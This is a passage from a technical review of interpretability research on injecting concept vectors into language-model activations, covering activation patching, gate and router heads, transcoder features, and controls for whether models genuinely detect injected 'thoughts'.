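A sweep over layers and tokens shows where a probe can decode an injection, but not which parts of the network the model's answer depends on. Attention patterns do not show this either. Hahami and colleagues found that every head in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B shifted its attention towards the altered sentence, but a head can do that without affecting the answer. To test whether a head affects the answer, a researcher has to change its output, as activation patching does, and see whether the answer changes.

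### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general procedure. For an injection experiment, it has four steps:

1. Run the prompt without an injection and store the outputs of the components of interest, such as attention heads or MLPs.
2. Run the same prompt with an injection and store the same outputs.
3. Run the prompt a third time in one of these two conditions, but replace one component's output with the stored value from the other condition. Let all later layers compute as normal.
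4. Compare the answer with the answer from the unpatched run.

Putting clean values into an injected run tests whether the component is needed. If the model no longer reports the altered sentence, its report depended on that component's response to the injection. Putting injected values into a clean run tests whether the component is enough. In that case the model may report a change although nobody has altered the sentence. (Heimersheim and Nanda use "clean" for the run that shows the behaviour, which here would be the injected one. They call the test of need "noising" and the test of sufficiency "denoising".)

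The two tests can disagree. Suppose that two heads, A and B, respond to the injection, and that a researcher patches only one of them at a time:

| What the report requires | Clean value in an injected run | Injected value in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The report disappears | Nothing happens |
| Either A or B | Nothing happens | A report appears |

A researcher who used only one direction would miss both heads in one of these cases.

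It is also easy to overrate a late component's importance when patching it into a clean run produces a report. Its stored value already reflects what earlier layers did with the injection, so the patch can work even if the model normally needs those earlier layers as well. Patching also finds only components whose outputs differ between the two runs. It can miss the heads that read the question or recognise the sentence numbers, which may be essential but do much the same thing with and without an injection.

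### Heads that affect whether the model reports a change

Zou and colleagues used both directions to trace their task with ten tokens and the option "none". They ran it with digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. The figures below are averages over these six versions unless stated otherwise.

At the final token, trials in which the model named a position began to separate from trials in which it answered "none" in the middle layers, before the layer at which the ten injection positions became clearly separable. The search for heads that affect whether the model reports a change therefore covered the layers just before that layer, and the search for heads that affect which position it reports covered that layer itself.

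Testing one head at a time would miss a group of heads that each contribute a little. For the first search, Zou and colleagues therefore trained two masks that each select exactly 32 heads together, while keeping the model's weights frozen. One mask selects heads whose values from an injected run, when placed in a clean run, most increase the model's preference for some position over "none". The other selects heads whose values from a clean run, when placed in an injected run, most reduce that preference. They call the selected heads gate heads.

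| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" in injected runs | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to clean values | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| "None" in clean runs | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| A position in clean runs | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with injected values in gate heads | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| A position in injected runs | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |

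Resetting the gate heads closes 85% to 94% of the gap between injected and clean runs. Supplying their injected values to a clean run closes 60% to 86% of the gap in the other direction. Removing the report is therefore easier than creating it, which would be expected if the report also depends on something outside the selected heads. The clean rates are again based on only 180 prompts per model.

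Patching any 32 heads at this depth might have some effect, so Zou and colleagues also patched ten random sets of each size from the same layers. The selected heads clearly outperformed the random ones in all three models only once a set had between 16 and 32 heads. They chose 32 because it was the smallest size at which this held in both directions. Those 32 heads are only 3% to 4% of all the heads in a model, but they are 14% of the heads in the searched layers of Qwen and 25% in the other two, so the signal is spread fairly widely within these layers.

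The heads that can trigger a report in a clean run also overlap only partly with the heads that an injected run depends on. The two masks share 18 heads in Qwen (about five expected by chance), 16 in Llama (about eight) and 18 in Gemma (about eight).

A search that rewards switching between "none" and a position will find heads that influence this choice, whether or not they respond specifically to alterations. These heads do respond to the injection, since their stored outputs differ between the two runs even though the text is the same. But they might respond just as strongly when the model is asked which of ten words is an animal and can answer "none". Patching the same heads in such a task would show how specialised they are.

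### Heads that affect which position it reports

For the location, Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time. Accuracy fell most when they patched two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma, all in the layer where the positions become separable. They call these router heads.

They then injected a vector at one token but forced the router heads, at the final token of the prompt, to attend only to the token after a different candidate that had no injection.

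| Answer after redirection | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the heads were forced to attend to | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| The position with the injection | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Any other position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| "None" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

Qwen and Llama mostly report the position the router heads attend to, even though nothing unusual is there. They also do this when the labels are shuffled, so a fixed association between positions and labels cannot explain the result. This is close to copying the number beside an unusual vector. The harder part of the task is directing the router heads' attention to the right position, which other components must do.

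Gemma's router heads have less control over the answer. With digits in their normal order, the model named the injected position more often than the redirected one (46.7% against 35.5%). Presumably the location also reaches the answer by another route.

### Combining the two groups

In a crossed test, Zou and colleagues started from a clean run, then set the gate heads to values from an injection at one position and the router heads to values from an injection at a different position.

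| Position named | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gate heads' values | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Source of the router heads' values | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Each of the other eight, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

In the crossed test, the reports clearly follow the router heads, and the gate heads' position appears hardly more often than any other. This test matters because the search partly predetermined the division of labour between the two groups of heads. While training the mask for clean runs, the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the correct token, which gave the search little reason to select heads that supply a location. The crossed test didn't have this restriction.

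The figures are percentages of all trials, including those that ended in "none". Of the trials in which the model named a position, 76% followed the router heads in Qwen, 66% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Llama often names a position even in a clean run, which probably accounts for many of the answers that didn't follow the router heads. Results also varied with the labels. Llama named the router heads' position in 68.0% of trials with ordered digits but 20.7% with shuffled number words. The researchers selected the heads using ordered digits only, yet the models named the router heads' position more often than the gate heads' position in all 18 combinations of model and label set.

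Location information alone was usually not enough for a report. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads in an injected run but kept injected values in the router heads, the models answered "none" in 76.3%, 53.9% and 73.7% of trials. They base their argument against a direct translation of the injected signal on this result, and it is evidence against a route that runs only through the router heads. But the same pattern would appear if the models answered "none" by default unless there was enough evidence of a disturbance, which would not require them to represent their own state.

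The two roles also overlap in part. Resetting only the router heads in injected runs raised the rate of "none" answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. In Gemma, some of the gate heads' influence also passes through the router heads. Giving the gate heads their injected values in clean runs raised position reports to 62.6% when the router heads could respond, but only to 42.7% when the researchers held the router heads at their clean values. In Llama, holding the router heads fixed changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

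### Why some concepts are easier to locate

At the same layer and relative strength, models locate some concepts far better than others. Zou and colleagues compared 100 concepts that the models located well with 100 from the bottom of their shortlist. With digits as labels, accuracy was 48.3% for the first group and 1.7% for the second in Qwen, 69.3% and 21.0% in Llama, and 83.7% and 18.3% in Gemma. Either the well-located concepts cause a larger change in the signal that reaches the gate heads, or the gate heads respond more strongly to a similar-sized change.

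A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of its query $q$ with that token's key. Let the rows of $\Delta K$ be the changes that an injection causes in the keys of the ten tokens that follow the candidates. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate components and gives, up to a constant factor, the resulting change in the attention scores:

$$\Delta K\,q = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k^\top q)\,u_k$$

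Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, $u_k$ gives its distribution over the ten tokens, and $v_k^\top q$ measures how well it lines up with the query. Even a large change has no effect on attention if it is at right angles to the query. Changes in the query also matter, but in all three models removing them reduced accuracy less than removing the changes in the keys did. Zou and colleagues split the head's output in a similar way, with the attention weights in place of the query.

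| Ratio of well-located to poorly located concepts | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the leading key change | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Its projection onto the query | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Size of the five leading output changes | 1.12–1.22 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.09–1.18 |
| Their alignment with the attention weights | 1.49–3.85 | 1.13–1.48 | 1.37–2.90 |

Alignment differs more than size does in every model, though only slightly in Llama. This helps explain why two injections with the same relative strength can have very different chances of detection. It also fits the models' poor results with random directions in this task. However, the comparison is observational, because nobody has changed the alignment while keeping the size fixed. Zou and colleagues suggest doing this next.

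Removing the five leading output changes from the gate heads tested whether these changes affect the answer. Accuracy on the well-located concepts fell from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. Removing the whole change in these heads' outputs left accuracy at 49.8% in Llama, compared with 1.4% in Qwen and 2.6% in Gemma. Llama can therefore often locate the injection without these heads' response to it. These heads came from the mask trained on clean runs, so in Llama, heads that can trigger a report are much less important for maintaining one.

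### Features that suppress a default "no"

Macar and colleagues looked for the components that Gemma 3 27B uses in their own task, detecting and naming an injected thought. They first tested whole components, with the thought injected at layer 37. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from clean runs, which had no injection, reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into a clean one. Removing whole attention layers one at a time had little effect.

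To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP, taking the same input and predicting the same output. In between, it uses a much larger set of features, about 262,000 per layer here, of which only a few are active at once. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the output, and researchers can often label it from the texts that activate it most. To change a feature from activation $F$ to a target value $T$, Macar and colleagues added

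$$(T-F)\,w$$

to the output of the real MLP, where $w$ is the feature's output direction.

The researchers selected the 200 features that most directly favour the answer "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. The most important gate normally responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no". Many of the gates are most active in clean runs and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. Restoring the gates to their clean values in injected runs reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the gates were set to their injected values in clean runs, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most favour "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. The injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening the model's default "no".

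Injections in either direction lower the gates' activation, a response that a single transcoder feature cannot compute from the injected vector alone. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the gates. Some of these "evidence carriers" are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to many different injections. Resetting all the carriers identified for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activation.

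The account is less precise for the carriers because there are so many of them. Resetting 441,000 carriers reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and adding their injected values to clean runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. A few hundred gates had a larger effect. The evidence may be spread over many features, as Macar and colleagues conclude, but the same results would occur if the selection rule picked up many features that respond to injections without contributing to detection.

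### How far the two accounts agree

In both experiments, the model answers "no" by default, and the injection has to overcome this. The components that affect whether the model reports a change differ from those that supply the details. When Macar and colleagues restored the gates to their clean values, detection fell by about three quarters. But when they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, restoring the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

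The two papers nevertheless use "gate" for nearly opposite things. Macar and colleagues' gates are active in clean runs and favour "no", while Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry the effects of the injection to the final token. In Gemma 3 12B, the gate heads lie 44% to 58% of the way through the network. Macar and colleagues injected their vectors at 60% of the depth of the larger Gemma, so heads in the equivalent layers would come before the injection. Relative depth is only a rough way to compare models of different sizes, but the two papers probably found different circuits.

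They may have found parts of the same process. If the injection is at an earlier token, attention heads have to bring the evidence to the end of the prompt, and MLP features there could then weaken the default answer. Measuring transcoder features during the ten-token task would show whether resetting the gate heads makes features that favour "none" more active.

Macar and colleagues found no important attention heads, but this is at most weak evidence against Zou and colleagues' result. They removed one attention layer at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues' gate heads are spread over several layers and have a clear effect only in large groups. Macar and colleagues also fitted probes before and after each of 50 heads added its output, to see whether any head helped to distinguish concepts that the model usually detects from those it usually misses, and none did. But both groups of concepts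 involve injections, so a head that signalled every injection equally well would not have helped to tell them apart.

Zou and colleagues' method has different gaps, because they did not study MLPs and patched heads only at the final token. They could miss heads that act earlier in the text, for example by making the token after the injection stand out. They criticise transcoders because a separately trained approximation may not match the model's own computation. That is a fair concern about the individual features. Selecting features by their direct effect on "No" also misses any that act through later layers. But the layer 45 result doesn't depend on a transcoder, and the interventions on features changed the real MLP's output.

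The transcoders are a bigger problem when comparing training stages. The most important gate responded much less clearly to injections in the base model than in the finished one. Macar and colleagues used transcoders trained on the finished model for both, so a poor fit to the base model could account for part of the difference. They also patched whole components, which avoids this problem, and again found no important layer in the base model. But the base model could not tell injected runs from clean ones, so there was little for patching to trace.

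### How patching can mislead

The replacement values can determine which components look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They created the comparison run by either swapping a name or adding strong Gaussian noise to its embedding. When they judged attention heads by the probability of the correct name, each method found six of the 13 main heads that earlier work had identified, but not the same six. With noise, one early head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

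In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made a group of MLP layers around layer 16 stand out. Their peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range and breaks some of its mechanisms, so they recommend swapping words instead.

A strong injection disturbs the model in much the same way. When researchers put clean values into an injected run, the replacements are ordinary activations, but injected values may be ones that no text would produce. This is acceptable for studying how the model responds to injections, but the components found this way may not be the ones that monitor anything during normal use. The crossed test is even further from normal use, because it combines gate and router values that would not occur together in any run with a single injection.

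The choice of metric matters as well. Zou and colleagues identified the router heads by the loss in accuracy, which changes only if a different answer comes out on top. A head that reduces the correct digit's lead from four logits to one has no effect on accuracy, while a much weaker head can change the answer when the lead is small. Probability has another weakness. If the right answer already has almost no probability, a component that lowers it further is hard to notice. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of two answers, $LD$, rescaled as

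$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{start}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{start}}}.$$

The patch replaces values in one run with values from the other, the source run. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's result.

In some models, later heads act as backups, taking over part of a task when researchers disable the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so resetting the original head showed only 30% of its effect. A small effect from one head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Patching groups of heads reduces this problem. A stricter check is to reset everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the model still gives the right reports.

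Patching a single direction within an activation carries a further risk, because it can open a route that neither of the original runs uses. Suppose that an injection shifts an activation by $\delta$ along a unit vector $a$, which later layers ignore. Another unit vector $b$, at right angles to $a$, strongly affects the answer, but the injection does not change it. A researcher who patches the direction $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ from the injected run into the clean one adds

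$$(\delta\,a^\top u)\,u = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(a+b).$$

The patch moves the activation along $b$ and changes the answer, so $u$ appears to carry the signal. But copying the whole activation would add only $\delta a$ and have no effect. A probe's direction can easily be a mixture of this kind, because researchers fit it to predict a label, not to match what later layers use. Researchers who patch a probe's direction should therefore also patch the full activation. If patching the single direction has the larger effect, that effect may come from a direction like $b$.

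The most important component in a tracing experiment may not be the best place to intervene. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to help Gemma report injections and added it to an MLP's output on every run. Tracing had pointed to layer 45, but the vector worked best at layer 29, where it raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. With the vector in place, the most important gate in layer 45 was less active and contributed less to the answer, while features in layers 58 to 61 contributed more. An intervention can change which components matter, so a researcher who wants to improve detection has to test it at different layers.

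## Asking the model whether it was altered

Component tracing identifies the parts of a network that produce a report, but it does not show whether the report reflects detection. A model that answers "yes" after an injection may have detected the change, or the injection may have made "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a single answer, so they need both runs without an injection and control questions.

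### Lindsey's injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told each Claude model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before that question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

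Lindsey used vectors for 50 words at four strengths from 1 to 8, at layers spread evenly through each network, with 50 trials per setting. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A trial succeeded only if the answer was coherent and claimed a detection before naming the right concept. The claim had to come first to meet the internality criterion, because a later claim could rest on the concept word the model had already written.

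Claude Opus 4.1 achieved its 20% success rate at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after writing the word. With 50 trials, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, and selecting the best setting biases the rate upward somewhat.

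The production models gave no false positives in 100 clean trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many. The base models Lindsey tried also had fairly high false-positive rates, and none named the right concept more often than it raised a false alarm. The false-positive rate also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said "yes" in 20% of clean trials and 42% of injected ones. Only 2 of the 50 answers from injected trials suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

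To check whether injections make the model answer "yes" more often in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The share of "yes" answers did not rise, though very strong injections made the answers incoherent. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming a detection could be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials.

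Random vectors were less effective. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The words the model named in these cases followed no pattern, so it can apparently report an injection without identifying what was injected.

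Two of Lindsey's other experiments do not depend on the model answering "yes". In one, Lindsey injected a concept vector at the tokens of an ordinary sentence and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Every model did both for the same sentence and concept well above chance, so the injection did not overwrite the text. In the other, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" at the earlier sentence, Opus 4 and 4.1 more often said they had meant to say the word. Injecting it after the reply did not have a similar effect, and the comparison also included injections of other, random concepts. A general push towards agreement would not depend on timing and content in this way. The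 experiment shows that the earlier activations influence the answer, but here they lead the model to a false conclusion.

### How an injection can raise "yes" on every question

Hahami and colleagues looked beneath the answers at the logits. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought at a particular sentence, and computed

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO}).$$

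The model answers "yes" when $L$ is positive. The tests covered 40 combinations of eight injection layers and five coefficients, with ten concepts and ten sentences each.

In clean runs, $L$ averaged −3.96. With a coefficient of 5 at layer 0, it rose by 3.19, so its average was

$$-3.96 + 3.19 = -0.77.$$

The average answer was therefore still "no". If we consider only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" at the average $L$ rose from 1.9% to 32%. Hahami and colleagues also report an adjusted accuracy, which subtracts the clean average before checking whether $L$ is positive. By that measure, the model detected 97.3% of injections. The adjustment removes the model's bias towards "no", but it also counts any $L$ above the clean average as a detection, so roughly half of all clean runs would count as detections too.

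They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions whose answer is "no". At the same setting, $L$ rose by 3.22. A corrected score subtracts this control shift from the detection shift:

$$S = (L^{\text{det}}_{\text{inj}} - L^{\text{det}}_{\text{clean}}) - (L^{\text{con}}_{\text{inj}} - L^{\text{con}}_{\text{clean}}) = 3.19 - 3.22 = -0.03$$

Across all 40 settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the corrected score averaged −0.01 with a spread of 0.03. The 97.3% therefore gives no evidence of detection in this model. This result does not extend to localisation, because a shift towards "yes" cannot help a model locate a change.

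Lindsey's control could miss such a shift because it counts answers. The table gives the probability of "yes" for different starting values of $L$ when an injection raises $L$ by 3.2, again ignoring all other answers.

| L in a clean run | "Yes" in a clean run | "Yes" after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 76.9% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| −12 | 0.0006% | 0.015% |

Suppose a model's logit for answering "yes" is −4 on the detection question and −12 on whether humans can breathe underwater. Adding the same amount to both logits could make the model report an injection in almost a third of trials while its factual answers appear unaffected. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened in Claude, because the published results give answer rates, not logits.

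Subtracting logits can hide a real detection effect if the injection makes the model less certain of everything, which shrinks every $L$ towards zero instead of adding a constant to it. If every $L$ shrinks by 40%, a detection question at −4 rises by 1.6 and a control question at −10 rises by 4. The corrected score is then −2.4, and a real detection effect of one or two logits would still leave it negative. Control questions should therefore start from about the same $L$ as the detection question, and some should have "yes" as the right answer.

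An informal follow-up with 14 open models from five families suggests that this matters in practice. The corrected score averaged 0.01, but that average is a poor guide to any one model, because scores ranged from +4.1 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.8 for one with 32 billion. The change in a question's score depended largely on its starting value, with strong "no" and strong "yes" answers both moving towards zero. The near-perfect match between detection and control questions in Llama 3.1 8B is thus unusual.

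### Detection in Qwen that the controls do not explain

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injected concept after the injection had stopped. Their main model was a programming version of Qwen2.5 32B. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers switched off the injection but kept the altered keys and values. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured the probability of a "yes" answer. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so any effect had to come through the stored keys and values.

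When the model was given only a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% in clean runs. The effect of the injection grew from about 0.4 to 4.4 in log-odds, which a general increase in the model's readiness to say "yes" would not explain.

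The control questions can be used to check both simple alternatives. For the table, I assume that the questions with a clear answer start at $L = -10$ or $L = +10$ and calculate what would happen if the injection had the same effect on them as on the detection question.

| Question | Measured change in "yes" | If every L rises by 4.4 | If every L shrinks to a twelfth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, with the document | +39.1 points | +39 | +39 |
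| Clear answer "no" | Under 0.2 points | +0.4 | About +30 |
| Clear answer "yes" | Under 0.2 points | 0 | About −30 |
| No clear answer, starting near 50% | At most 8.0 points | About +49 | 0 |

If injections had raised $L$ equally on all questions, those without a clear answer would have moved almost to 100%, and if injections had shrunk $L$ on all questions, the clear answers would have become uncertain. Neither happened. But the results are less reassuring for a third kind of control, questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections changed the probability on these by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than they changed the detection answer. An injection may therefore particularly affect questions where the model's "no" is easily changed. Random noise of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the vector also matters.

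The results depended heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the experiment with six documents or fillers, and averaged the accuracy on injected and clean runs. This average ranged from close to 50%, which is chance, to 84%. The best combination asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, after a stretch of filler text, and did not mention injected thoughts. A model could answer that question correctly only because the concept was influencing it, without detecting that anyone had interfered. Telling the model, wrongly, that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the correct description, so it probably could not identify what kind of change they had made.

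The helpful document does not help every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, whereas Qwen2.5 72B reached 88.6% with it. Someone who tests a new model with a single prompt could easily see it fail when it would do well with another prompt, or see it do well when it would fail with another.

### Signals that fade before the answer

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen 32B, the difference between injected and clean runs appeared around layer 48, was largest at layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. The model's answers therefore show less of the difference than its output matrix can extract from activations a few layers earlier. Later layers have yet to process those activations, though, so an early reading is not quite a suppressed answer.

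Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in clean runs, but it fell again in late layers. Injections lowered this ratio on unrelated questions with the answer "no", which is hard to reconcile with a general shift towards "yes". Because the comparison uses ratios, it also avoids the weakness of counting answers.

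Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to deny unusual abilities, that claims to have such abilities may already be unlikely in ordinary text, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no". They tested none of these explanations. They cite a relevant result from Macar and colleagues, who found that removing the direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

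Those two increases need not mean that the model got better at distinguishing injected from clean runs. If "yes" had a probability of 0.5% in clean runs, which would often appear as 0% in a small sample, raising $L$ by 2.7 in every run would produce roughly both increases. Removing the refusal direction may mainly have lowered the threshold for saying "yes". The low false-positive rates show that the model does not say "yes" indiscriminately, but they do not rule out a shift towards "yes" caused by the injection itself. Macar and colleagues' mechanism, in which injections weaken features that favour "no", leaves the same question open unless those features are specific to questions about injections.

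### Naming the injected concept

Correctly naming the injected concept may be no better evidence of awareness than a bare "yes". A model is unlikely to guess "volcanoes" by chance, but once it has begun a sentence such as "The thought is about", the injected vector can supply the ending. This objection is known as causal bypassing, because the injection causes a correct report without going through any awareness of the injected state. Hahami and colleagues credit the objection to Morris and Plunkett.

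Lindsey requires the model to make the claim before it writes the concept word. This blocks part of this route, because something has to produce the "yes" before the vector can produce the name. Naming the concept afterwards adds little evidence, and Lindsey accepts that it is unsurprising for a model to go on to talk about a concept while the injection is active.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made bypassing harder. After removing the injection, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read off the probabilities of the digits. A vector for "death" does not directly favour the digit 4. They measured success by mutual information, the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept $C$:

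$$I(C;A) = H(C) - H(C \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy in bits. The highest possible score is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, the entropy of nine equally likely concepts. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, about as much as reliably telling three equally likely options apart. At layer 62, the model identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

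The numbered list rules out a simple urge to say the word, but not a weaker form of bypassing in which traces of "death" in the stored values make the matching item stand out. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such a test shows that the injection's effects persist, but not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Their best identification result also came from a prompt under which detection was no better than chance.

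Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments, which used 821 concepts and Lindsey's prompt, separate detection from naming more clearly. Neither Qwen nor Llama gave a false positive, but with only 30 clean runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain possible.

| Rate, averaged over strengths | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the worst and best layers | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
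| Correct concept at the worst and best layers | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong concepts | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Most of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Even excluding "apple", its wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content of the injection, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept. The results therefore support the paper's claim that the models detect something unusual and then fill in a default word. But wrong guesses come only from trials where naming failed, so they don't rule out that content plays a part when the model names the concept correctly.

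Further experiments changed detection and naming by different amounts. In one, the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the injected concept itself, for example "Bread." Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while the largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1% at another. Seeing the word would be expected to help a model name it, but the visible word alone never led either model to claim an injection in a clean run. In another experiment with Qwen, stopping the injection before the answer greatly reduced correct naming, as causal bypassing would predict. Correct names also came later in the answers than wrong ones, which suggests that the vector takes time to override the default guess.

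The informal follow-up gives similar evidence. Fourteen models were asked whether they detected a thought about a named concept while either that concept or a very different one was injected. In none of them did the matching injection raise "yes" significantly more than the other one. A detection signal that doesn't identify the concept can still be more sensitive to some directions than others, which would fit Lindsey's observation that Claude detects some injected concepts more readily than others.

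### False claims under injection

Unrelated factual questions are easy controls because the model strongly favours one answer. Lederman and Mahowald also used questions that resemble the detection prompt but whose correct answer is "no". When they asked whether another model had received an injection, Qwen answered "yes" at many layers as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. When they asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, it answered "yes" 29% of the time at layer 30 with strength 6. They also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and 16.3% of Qwen's coherent answers were "yes".

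These rates are too high to ignore, although none reached the detection rate at that setting. The injection evidently makes Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to strange claims when the prompt leads up to them. In their later experiments, Lederman and Mahowald use only layers and strengths at which the model seldom answers "yes" about another model. This is sensible for studying detection where that effect interferes least. But choosing settings for their low control rate also makes the gap between the detection and control rates look larger than it would on new data, so estimating it requires separate trials.

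### Answers that researchers leave out

Strong injections often produce garbled text, and how these answers are scored can change the detection rate several-fold. Lindsey requires a coherent answer for success, so a garbled one counts as a failure. Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers from the total. The 53.9% for Qwen is therefore not comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1, for which Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept.

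If a share $c$ of the injected runs gives usable answers and a share $d$ of those answers reports an injection, the detection rate over all injected runs is at least $cd$. It could be as high as $cd + (1-c)$ if the model detected every injection that left it unable to answer. With $c = 0.4$ and $d = 0.5$, a published rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from 20% to 80%. Lederman and Mahowald kept injection strengths at which at least 5% of the answers were coherent at every layer and detection peaked at 25% or more. At 5% coherence, a detection rate of 50% among coherent answers means a correct report in one injected trial out of forty. Requiring a minimum detection peak also selects settings by the outcome being measured. Papers should always report the share of usable answers next to the detection rate, separately for injected and clean runs.

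### Eight models at chance

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara found no usable ability to detect altered activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 while each model read a question from one of twelve standard benchmarks, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The alterations included setting activations to zero, rescaling them and adding noise. They did not represent concepts and stopped before the model generated its answer, so they could not introduce a concept word into the reply.

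Each altered run had three comparisons. A sham run used the same item and question without any alteration. A random perturbation tested whether the model responded to disturbance in general. A separate, unaltered copy of the model judged from the visible text alone. Ferrara tried to match the random perturbation to the alteration by its effect on the model's next-word probabilities as well as its length, because a random change of equal length often disrupts the model less. The match was good in Qwen2.5 7B, with divergences of 0.231 and 0.234. In Mistral 7B the random perturbation had about 40% more effect than the alteration, and in the other six models it was set to a standard length without matching the effect.

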